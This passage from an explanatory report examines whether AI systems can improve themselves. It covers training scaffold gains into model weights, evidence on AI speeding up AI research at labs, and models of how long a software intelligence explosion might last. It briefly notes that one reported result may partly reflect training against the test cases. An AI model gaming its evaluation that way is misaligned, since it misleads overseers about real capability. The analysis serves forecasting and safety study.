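Researchers call the third step distillation, which means training a model to reproduce the behaviour of a larger or slower system. If distillation works perfectly, the agent solves 30 repairs in the plain scaffold. The loop can continue only if a new scaffold raises the trained model's score again, say to 38, and so gives the model new successes to learn from.

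DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, used the first three steps to learn chess, Go and shogi. Given a position, its network assigned each move a probability and estimated who would win. A search program then explored where the promising moves led, running 800 simulations before each move in training. The search usually chose better moves than the network alone. Training adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game, so the next search started from better estimates.

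The search remained useful after the network had learned from it many times. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero, the earlier Go program, at 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 without it. A network can't do in one pass everything that a search does in hundreds of passes. The same may be true of scaffolds. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) considers two reasons why a model might fail to absorb a scaffold, which are that it might need to be larger or to take more reasoning steps. Such a gap helps the loop because it leaves the model something to learn from the scaffold.

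Games are the easy case because the rules identify the winner exactly, so AlphaZero never learned from a wrongly scored game. It also played against itself, so its opponent got harder to beat as it improved. A coding agent needs someone to supply harder bugs to repair and tests that catch bad repairs. Even in games, AlphaZero's rating rose steeply and then flattened. People wrote its search program, which never changed, so the fourth step was missing.

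### Better logs and self-written lessons

A scaffold that produces better work might also produce better training data. In *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the scaffold, the first part of this loop, while keeping the model fixed. Their scaffold is a text that assigns roles to several agents and specifies what information they pass to each other. After each attempt, one model compares the result with the previous result, and another uses the history of comparisons to revise the text. Each round needs only one new attempt and one comparison.

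The method was tested on 30 machine-learning research tasks that a model had written from job advertisements. After two revisions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at "high" reasoning effort beat the same model at maximum effort on 20 of the 30. Claude Opus 4.8 also beat its own higher-effort settings after two revisions, and cost up to 60% less than a setting that creates its own team of agents. However, models judged both the revisions and the final results by the same criteria, so part of the gain may reflect the judges' preferences. Logs that lead to better reports are also not necessarily better training data.

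SEAL, from the paper *Self-Adapting Language Models* by Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), has a model write its own training data. The model reads a passage and writes notes on what follows from it. A small fine-tuning run trains the model on the notes, and the model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning rewards the notes that led to better answers.

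With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was 32.7% before any training and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Training on the model's own notes raised it to 39.7%, and after two rounds of reinforcement learning, the model's new notes raised it to 47.0%. Notes written by the much larger GPT-4.1 gave 46.3%. This is a small but real case of a model getting better at improving itself. However, the model was only learning facts from short passages, and two rounds are too few to show whether the improvement would continue.

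### Scaffold gains without the scaffold

Logs from one scaffold can be poor training data for a model that will later work in another. In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) addressed this by having the student model work in a plain scaffold from the start. A second agent, guided by a more elaborate scaffold, reviewed each response before it took effect and corrected it where necessary. They then fine-tuned the student on the corrected logs, which contained only actions that the student could take by itself.

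The student, Qwen3.5-9B, averaged 23.3% on spreadsheet, app and chemistry tasks in the plain scaffold and 41.7% in the elaborate one. After training, it scored 44.3% in the plain scaffold, so the elaborate scaffold's whole gain had moved into the weights. It also used 27% to 86% fewer tokens per task. These results are not yet evidence that a model can improve itself, because the method also lets a different, stronger model do the reviewing.

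In *Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) used one model, Qwen-3.8-27B, throughout. The model attempted about 3,000 command-line tasks in three scaffolds. It solved 565 with the best scaffold and 759 across all three, so using several scaffolds gave it more successes to learn from.

The model then turned successful attempts into step-by-step plans. Acting as a critic, it rejected plans that gave away the answer, and it used its criticism to write new drafts. Finally, it followed the accepted plans to solve the tasks again in a plain scaffold. This produced 11,094 new successful logs for fine-tuning, with the plans removed. The table compares the resulting model with the original and with a version trained directly on the 2,001 original successes. Scores are average success rates over three runs.

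| Benchmark | Original model | Trained on original logs | Trained on rewritten logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 51.7% | 43.8% | 70.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0% | 1.4% | 6.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 3.2% | 6.1% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 31.0% | 42.5% | 54.0% |
| Software Terminal 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |

On Terminal-Bench 2, the original model scored 58.4% in the best of the three scaffolds and solved 68.5% of the tasks in at least one of them. The trained model scored 70.1% in a plain scaffold, which suggests that training added more than those scaffolds had brought out. The comparison between the two trained models is less clear, because one was trained on more than five times as many logs. On a separate set of 46 very long tasks, the trained model made more partial progress but still completed none.

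"Recursive" in the title of Li and colleagues' paper refers to the repeated redrafting of plans. They trained the scaffold's gains into the model's weights once, and say that they don't assume an autonomous recursive cycle.

A scaffold that helps a model before training can hinder it afterwards. In *Training with Harnesses* (2026), a model learned from a scaffold that drafted an answer to a legal question and then checked it against similar cases. After training, the model could compare possible charges by itself. When the researchers reattached the scaffold, it supplied cases that often pointed to an obvious but wrong charge. Each round of training may therefore need a new scaffold, and sometimes a simpler one.

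### Scaffold edits combined with weight updates

*SIA* reported experiments in May 2026 in which the Feedback-Agent could edit the scaffold or train the model, gpt-oss-120b. It edited the scaffold until progress stalled, then used reinforcement learning to train a small set of weights added to the model. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Task | First scaffold | Scaffold edits only | Scaffold edits, then training | Previous best |
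|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying Chinese criminal charges | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| Speed of a graphics-chip routine | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1.292 |
| Removing noise from gene data | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

Scaffold edits produced most of the gain on the first and third tasks and almost none of it on the second, where training cut the routine's running time from 12,483 to 1,017 microseconds. *SIA* gives no scores for training without scaffold edits, so the table can't show how much the edits still mattered once training began.

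The 70.1% result on criminal charges may also partly reflect practice on the test. *SIA* describes the training attempts as programs run against the test cases, and those runs may have supplied the reward. On the gene data, the trained model's decisive step was two lines of code that removed negative counts and rounded the rest to whole numbers. The model learned this rule through training, but anyone who knew it could have put it in the prompt.

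Qi, He and colleagues (2026) make the missing comparison in *VACE*, but on different tasks. They trained Qwen3.5-9B in several ways with the same tools. Their own method, VACE, alternates training with scaffold edits and keeps an edit only if it raises the updated model's score on separate validation tasks. The scores below are for test tasks not used in this process.

| Method | Questions about documents | Office workflows |
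|---|---|---|
| No changes | 32.1 | 50.3 |
| Scaffold edits only | 35.3 | 61.6 |
| Training only | 38.8 | 66.1 |
| All scaffold edits, then training | 40.7 | 65.4 |
| Alternating, without the extra validation | 40.7 | 68.3 |
| Alternating, with validation (VACE) | 45.3 | 75.2 |

Finishing the scaffold before training, as *SIA* did in its experiments, barely helped compared with training alone, with a lead of only two of the 109 document questions. VACE gained 13.2 points on those questions, more than the total of 9.9 that scaffold edits and training gained separately. On office workflows it gained 24.9 points, slightly less than the sum of the separate gains, 11.4 and 15.8. Qi and colleagues trained each version only once, so the exact differences are uncertain. It is clearer that proposed edits need validation, since 17 of the 44 lowered the score.

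Training can also make previously unhelpful scaffold edits useful. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) alternated short periods of training and scaffold search. On competition maths, the untrained Qwen3.5-2B ran out of space in about 96% of its attempts, and no scaffold could prevent this. Scaffold search alone reached 0.4% accuracy, training alone reached 15.4%, and alternating between them reached 24.8%.

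After a little training, a scaffold search using 4,608 attempts raised the share of readable final answers by 3.5 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points from ten times as many attempts without training. The fourth step requires this effect, in which a stronger model gains more from a new scaffold. But the model was very small and had an unusually basic fault. Kim and colleagues also chose the best pair of model and scaffold by its test score, which somewhat inflates the final accuracy.

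### Cycle times and costs

A fine-tuning run can be very short. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked answers in 26 minutes, using 16 chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published unusually complete figures for larger runs. In December 2024 it reported the cost of pretraining its V3 model, and in 2025 the cost of the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into the reasoning model R1-Zero. The table uses DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour for all three runs.

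| Change | Example | Time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | One search with GEPA, the prompt optimiser | Seconds to write an edit, hours to search | $14 |
| Fine-tuning | *s1* | 26 minutes on 16 chips | $14 |
| Reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 198 hours on 512 chips | $202,000 |
| Full pretraining | DeepSeek-V3 | About 54 days on 2,048 chips | $5.3 million |

These figures leave out staff, failed experiments and data collection. In the scaffold-to-weights loop, collecting data may take much longer than fine-tuning. Li and colleagues ran 27,491 attempts to find successful ones to rewrite. At an assumed ten minutes each, that is 191 days of work in sequence, or about two days with 100 agents running at once. The scaffold search that comes before data collection also takes time. One described in *Co-Harness* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) produced 22 versions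 in just over 200 hours.

A full round for a model of this size therefore probably takes a few days to a few weeks. A leading laboratory would need longer for a much larger model, especially if it tested each version for safety before letting that version edit anything.

### Objections to training on a model's own successes

Fine-tuning may improve a model only at the tasks it practises. *SIA* trained separately for each task, and skill at writing one routine for a graphics chip is weak evidence of skill at research. Li and colleagues' results are more encouraging because the gains extended to several sets of command-line tasks. Ye and colleagues also trained a single model for all three of their fields. But they cite a study in which coding agents trained with feedback from several scaffolds did no better than other agents in a new, minimal scaffold, so broad practice doesn't guarantee transfer.

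A model can also forget old skills as it learns new ones. When SEAL trained on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell. In a related problem, the model trained on the original logs started repeating the same actions without making progress, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2 fell from 51.7% to 43.8%. Developers can mix old material into each run, limit how far the weights move, or return to the original model each time and train it on all the successes so far. All three help, but the last makes each round longer than the one before.

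Loss of diversity could be harder to notice. If a model learns mainly from its most common successful method, it may stop trying the unusual ones that a later search would need. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when both had many attempts. This suggests that training made good answers more likely without adding many new ones.

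Using several scaffolds should reduce the problem, since 288 of the 759 tasks that Li and colleagues' model solved were solved with only one of the scaffolds. Their trained model also shows no sign of collapse. Allowing three attempts instead of one raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2 by 4.1 points, compared with 5.3 for the original model. But the losses Yue and colleagues found appear over many more than three attempts.

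Wrong labels are the most serious difficulty outside games, because they become more common as the tasks get harder. Suppose a test wrongly accepts 5% of bad repairs. If the agent solves 20% of the tasks, 4 in every 100 attempts are false successes, and they make up a sixth of the training data. If it solves only 2%, false successes outnumber real ones by more than two to one. Better tests reduce the error rate, as do checks for leaked answers, which Recursive Self-Rewrite uses. But to gain new abilities, the loop must learn from tasks it rarely solves, and on those even a good test may accept more failures than successes.

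### Evidence over several rounds

An experiment to show that the loop compounds would need at least three or four full rounds, each with the same budget and measured on new tasks. Each newly trained model would edit its own scaffold, while the original model would keep making the edits in a comparison run. The loop would be compounding if the trained editors' lead over the original model kept growing.

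Chen, Xiao and colleagues ran two full rounds with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on three sets of competition maths problems. With an improved scaffold but no training, the models averaged 58.5%. The first round raised this to 73.5% and the second to 78.9%. The second gain was about a third as large as the first, although they describe the gains as compounding. Having fewer errors left to fix doesn't fully explain the drop, since the first round eliminated 36% of the remaining errors and the second only 20%. In one of the six combinations of model and test, the second gain was larger, at 11.6 points compared with 9.8, a difference of about half a problem.

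VACE ran for longer, and its validation score on office workflows rose from 53.1 to 81.4 over 32 proposed scaffold edits, so alternating scaffold edits with training can keep working for many rounds. On the document questions, the score reached 60.4 but then fell to 47.2 by the end, because some of the training made the model worse. These scores were measured on the tasks used to choose which edits to keep, not on held-out tasks.

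None of these experiments compares trained editors with the original ones, and none has shown compounding gains on held-out tasks. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* comes closer to closing the loop than *SIA*, whose editor never changed, because it trains one 8-billion-parameter model both to solve tasks and to edit its scaffold. On text classification, it performed about as well as *Meta-Harness*, which uses a much stronger outside model to write the scaffolds. A small model can therefore learn to edit its own scaffold, but a comparable final score doesn't show that each version was better than the last at improving its successor.

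## Is AI research done by AI agents enough to sustain acceleration?

AI agents already speed up AI research, but probably not enough to keep progress accelerating if the supply of researchers and chips stopped growing. The best public estimate is that this feedback is a little over half as strong as it would need to be. Both the estimated strength and the required strength are rough figures, and plausible changes to either could reverse the result.

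### From an agent's experiment to the next model

In the research loop, a scaffold lets a model write training code and run experiments. Anthropic tests this kind of work by giving each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run faster while still passing a set of checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

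The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so Anthropic warns against reading 52 as the speed-up of a real training run. Comparing the models with each other and with people is more informative.

A better scaffold can make an agent a more productive researcher the same day, but it still takes a training run to incorporate the agent's discoveries into the model's weights. Progress then accelerates only if each new model speeds up research enough to bring the next improvement sooner.

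### The condition for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a condition on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If having 1% more researchers leads to 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5.

The main quantity in their model is algorithmic efficiency, A, which measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. By one measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold. The rate at which researchers add to A is Ȧ ("A dot"), and C is the capability of AI systems. The condition uses three elasticities:

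- s is the elasticity of Ȧ to A. It measures self-feedback, meaning how past discoveries affect the next ones directly. They can provide new tools and ideas, but they also use up the easy discoveries.
- c is the elasticity of C to A, or how much better algorithms improve AI systems.
- d is the elasticity of Ȧ to C, or how much better AI systems speed up the search for algorithms.

The core feedback loop runs from algorithms to capability and back to algorithms, so its strength is d × c. Progress in algorithms accelerates without any growth in outside inputs if:

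s + d × c > 1

The threshold is 1 because A grows at a constant percentage rate when Ȧ rises in proportion to A. Suppose s and c are both 0.5. If d is 0.6, the total is 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, and each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last. If better agents raise d to 1.4, the total is 1.2, and each doubling takes less time than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes eight months and that the numbers of researchers and chips stay constant.

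| Doubling of efficiency | Total of 0.8 | Total of 1 | Total of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| Second | 9.2 months | 8 months | 7.0 months |
| Third | 10.6 months | 8 months | 6.1 months |
| Fourth | 12.1 months | 8 months | 5.3 months |
| Tenth | 27.9 months | 8 months | 2.3 months |

AI systems contribute to research in all three columns, so a contribution alone is not evidence of acceleration. Economists have found that self-feedback is well below 1 in other industries, from farming to semiconductors. Those industries kept up steady progress only by continually increasing their research effort. AI research has done the same so far, and if that effort stopped growing, the core loop would have to make up the difference.

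### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

Nobody has measured all three elasticities, so Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition to isolate the part they know least about. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and ask how much research effort must rise to gain each extra point.

The argument starts from recent history. Laboratories roughly tripled both their research staff and their computing power for experiments each year, and algorithmic efficiency also roughly tripled each year. The return to research, which is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, is therefore about 1.

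The index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, tripling their efficiency adds about seven points. To keep progress going at the same rate without new staff or chips, those seven points would have to triple research effort, which requires research effort to rise by 1/6.5, or about 15%, per point.

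Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would therefore meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15% more productive.

The estimate of the actual figure is much cruder. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period. For the end, they use a poll in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Meeting the 15% threshold over the same period would have required a roughly tenfold rise.

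Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in METR's survey put their own gains at between 1.4-fold and twofold. A twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4% per point. The poll also asked people about their own output. Research needs chips for experiments as well as people's work, so total research effort would have risen by less.

An average over 16 points could also hide a recent increase. Suppose AI had raised output 1.5-fold after the first eight points and fourfold after all 16. The average gain per point would still be 9%, but it would have risen from about 5% in the first half to about 13% in the second. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

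The threshold is just as uncertain, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The table applies their formula to the other estimates they cite, keeping the assumption that research effort triples each year.

| Estimated yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Rise in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small training runs) | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (the largest training runs) | 18% |
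| 3-fold (the figure they use) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 7% |

If the highest estimate is right, the threshold is 7%, and even the rough 9% estimate would exceed it. But research effort may have grown faster than the formula assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If that growth greatly increased total research effort, each unit of effort has been producing less progress than the formula assumes, and the threshold should be higher. The calibration is too uncertain to show which side of the threshold AI research is on, so it is useful mainly for identifying what to measure.

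### What the laboratories report

AI labs have the best evidence about their own research, but they choose what to publish and have a commercial interest in how that evidence looks. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

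Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that the eightfold rise in code still implies a large gain in productivity. If researchers spent half their time coding, and each project needed a fixed amount of code and other work, they could at most double their projects, and therefore their code, even if coding took no time. The eightfold rise suggests that the other work is less of a bottleneck than this. Kwa calculates that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

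Others at METR disagree with Kwa. One reader of his post said a large increase in code could bring little benefit, because the reader's team could now test more product ideas in code but found good ones about as often as before.

The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, who compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey from Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and broad questions. METR's research has also found that people are poor at estimating how much AI helps them.

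Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a different measure, which Anthropic published in September. It uses a scale from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It did not reach AL5 in any area.

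Anthropic calculated the index from internal records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI work may be unreliable.

The index measures who does the work, not how much more work gets done, so even an accurate index would not give us the elasticity in the condition. If tasks that once took 26% of researchers' time now took none, they could do about 35% more work (1 ÷ 0.74). The true gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, or smaller, since supervision takes time.

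OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that OpenAI's next goal is a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) summarises further details the company published on 18 November. Its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

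OpenAI warned that some of the increase may come from researchers changing which tasks they give to agents. Agents' success also varies greatly by type of work. They completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Researchers could hand all monitoring to agents without making discoveries much faster.

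At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the average researcher used $2,400 worth of agents per day in October, 62% more than in September. If spending grows faster than the research it produces, the loop increasingly depends on outside inputs. OpenAI's figures don't show whether this is happening, because they include the success rate and the spending but not the total amount of research.

Google has been less specific. Its co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", according to *2027*, a personal newsletter by therandomarchivist.

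### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on acceleration is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in early November. METR spent 11 weeks on it and had access to confidential research, staff interviews and results from unreleased models. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

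METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. METR found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the core stages of training entirely by itself. It also found no conclusive evidence of a major obstacle that would slow progress over the next year.

Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic also redacted the evidence that METR considered most useful for the 80% estimate, saying it might help competitors, so outsiders can't check the most important part of the argument. The assessment is still better evidence than a staff poll, because METR examined how fast the models had improved as well as what employees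 believed.

If both figures are right, AI added about 70% to the previous speed of progress (80% of the 90% increase). That is substantial, but much smaller than the fourfold gain in the staff poll. The time research takes to reach a new model may explain part of the gap. Bottlenecks elsewhere in the research process, or overestimates by the staff, could explain the rest.

An increase in speed is also not the same as self-sustaining acceleration. Anthropic's staff and computing power kept growing during this period, so the measurement can't show what would have happened if they had stayed the same. Further assessments could show whether the speed keeps rising, but it would still be hard to separate the effect of AI from that of more staff and computing power.

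### Computing power for experiments

Laboratories use far more computing power for research than for training the final versions of their models. In 2024, only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went on final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Most of the rest went on experiments. If ten researchers already keep all of a laboratory's chips busy, replacing them with 1,000 equally good agents would produce many more ideas but no more experiments, and running the agents would take up some of the chips.

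Better researchers can get more from the same chips by choosing more informative experiments and writing faster code. How far this can go depends on whether research labour can substitute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this from how laboratories responded to changing prices, but their results were inconclusive.

A fixed supply of chips might also slow progress by limiting the size of training runs. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with a formula in which T is training compute:

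C = min(A, T) × T

If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A any further has no effect until T also grows. In this extreme case, automated researchers could keep improving algorithms while the models stayed the same.

Forethought expects AI progress to accelerate, but it takes this possibility seriously. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), it suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing, and accepts that this "could very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion. In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, halving the return to research would raise the threshold from 15% to about 31% per point.

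One reply is that researchers found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected to have more compute each year. If compute stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that work well in small runs, as many academic laboratories do now. This is plausible, but we can't infer from past rates of progress how many such algorithms there are.

Another reply is that compute doesn't have to stay fixed. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops to their model and show that progress could accelerate even if the core loop were too weak to sustain acceleration alone. However, they expect the economic loops to work more slowly than the core loop. Building data centres takes time, and developers cancelled at least 20 projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

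### Data beyond human examples

Better training data may account for much of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress. Developers have improved their data partly by removing bad text, paying experts for demonstrations and building practice tasks from software that people wrote. All three methods draw on human skill, and Forethought expects further improvement to become harder once AI systems need examples better than the best people can provide.

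It also describes a "paradigm tax" on new inventions. Today's models learned how the Transformer, the design behind most language models, works partly from the millions of posts, tutorials and programs people have written about it. If an AI system invents a replacement, nobody will have written about it. The system can add its own description to the next model's training data, but current models need many varied examples to learn a concept well, and producing them takes time and compute.

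Forethought thinks these problems would slow an intelligence explosion without preventing acceleration, and would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. Suppose three successive improvements would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If poor data makes each one take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, but each still takes half as long as the one before.

This argument depends on the handicap staying about the same. If it multiplied the three durations by 2, 4 and 8, each improvement would take 24 months and the acceleration would disappear. Forethought argues that the loss of human examples should affect each stage about equally. That is more plausible for programming and mathematics than for choosing research projects, where answers take much longer to check.

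Cunningham and colleagues are more cautious about data. They think filtering text probably gave a one-time gain, although AI systems may be able to automate data production for later stages of training.

### Narrow gains and lossy self-improvement

Agents may also run out of the improvements they are good at finding. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' first gains cost less, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' results come from a single run, but most of the scaffold searches showed a similar pattern.

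Agents could therefore cause a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose training a model has two parts that each use 50 units of compute, and agents can improve only one of them. Reducing that part's compute tenfold cuts the total from 100 units to 55, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Reducing it tenfold again cuts the total only to 50.5, a further gain of 9%, because the other part still uses 50 units.

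Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to help most with work that is easy to check, such as running models more efficiently or getting better results from a finished model. Scaffold design fits this description. It could speed up research for a while and then stop helping much, even if designing new models remained as hard as before.

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert considers this narrowness one of three sources of friction. Agents can lower a single measure of error, but a laboratory has to improve many abilities at once without damaging others. He says that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. He also remembers the excitement during his doctoral studies about AutoML, a field that tried to automate the design of AI models, and says it never changed his job. Language models can do much more than AutoML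 systems could, so that field's failure is only weak evidence about them.

Lambert's second source of friction is the difficulty of using many agents at once. A researcher who directs three or four agents may gain a great deal, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40 every day, and hardly anyone could for 300. Agents built on similar models also tend to suggest similar ideas. OpenAI's researchers are still near the bottom of this range. At their busiest times, two-thirds of them ran four or more agents at once, so their experience doesn't yet test his prediction about hundreds of agents.

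The third is that laboratories have limited money and chips, and people decide which projects get them. Lambert expects rapid progress in 2026 but thinks the longer trend will look more linear than exponential. METR's finding of a 1.9-fold speed-up is compatible with this view if the speed-up soon levels off. Another increase of the same size the following year would be strong evidence against Lambert's view.

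### Research judgement

Choosing which problems to study and which results to trust may be the hardest part of research to automate. Anthropic tested a small part of this skill using 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive direction. It showed different Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025.

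Anthropic had selected moments when the researcher went wrong, so the 64% figure doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's staff. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test is stronger evidence that the models are improving than that they have caught up with the researchers.

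Anthropic also asked a group of Claude agents to work on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They designed all their own experiments, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

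OpenAI's November report is better evidence of who supplies the important ideas in real projects. Researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same day as the report, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

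The researchers disagreed about how long people would keep their advantage in ideas. Some complained that agents lacked "research taste" and produced poor work that needed close checking. Infobae also reports that one had no confidence that the advantage would last much longer.

Anthropic argues that AI could greatly accelerate research even if it never learned good judgement, because most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Agents can increasingly do this work while people choose the direction. The company accepts that the remaining human work would limit the speed of research. Its staff already produce code faster than people can review it.

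Suppose choosing research directions takes 5% of researchers' time and agents do everything else instantly. Research could then go at most 20 times as fast, because choosing directions would still take as long as before. That speed-up would transform the field, but more capable agents could not increase it further unless they also took over some of the choosing.

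## How long would a takeoff last with retraining and without it?

In the simplest published model, a takeoff lasts from about six weeks to eight months if improvements take effect at once, and from about three months to more than two years if developers must keep retraining the AI. The model comes from Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson. In the model, the takeoff starts when AI fully automates AI research, and the supply of chips stays fixed from then on.

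### The returns to research

Davidson's model depends on a number called r, the returns to software research. Eth and Davidson (2025) define r in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. "Software" here means everything except hardware, including training methods, data, prompts and scaffolds. Software doubles when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips.

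Whether progress accelerates depends on how long each doubling of software takes compared with the one before:

1. If S is the level of software and Q is cumulative research, S is proportional to Qʳ. To double S, Q must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last.
2. AI systems do all the research, so each doubling of software also doubles the amount of research they do per month.
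3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

Each doubling takes the same time if r is exactly 1, less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. This is the elasticity condition of Cunningham and colleagues applied to a laboratory that no longer needs human researchers.

Eth and Davidson give an example in which one AI system writes one research paper a month, and the first doubling of software takes two papers. Suppose each later doubling takes 50% more papers than the last. After two months there are two copies of the system, which write the next three papers in 1.5 months. Four copies then write 4.5 papers in just over a month. The doubling times add up to eight months, at which point software would become infinite. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5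 months, and progress keeps slowing. By the formula above, r is about 1.7 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

The formula also shows how quickly progress accelerates. Each doubling of software doubles the pace of progress 1 − 1/r times, so the pace doubles once after N software doublings, where:

N = 1 / (1 − 1/r) = r / (r − 1)

Software must double N times before the pace doubles. N is five if r is 1.25 and three if r is 1.5. A lower N means faster acceleration.

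This version of the formula assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much useful research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) drops that assumption because researchers duplicate each other's work and need computing power for experiments. It adds p, the number of times the pace of progress doubles when research labour doubles, and N becomes r / (p(r − 1)). The paper's central value for p is 0.3, so twice the labour makes progress only 23% faster. With r at 2.5, this gives an N of 5.6, which the paper rounds to 5. An N of about 5 can therefore result from modest returns with no wasted labour or from high returns with a lot of waste.

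### Why five doublings become six

Davidson's central guess for N is about 5, though he thinks it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10. Retraining adds one more doubling.

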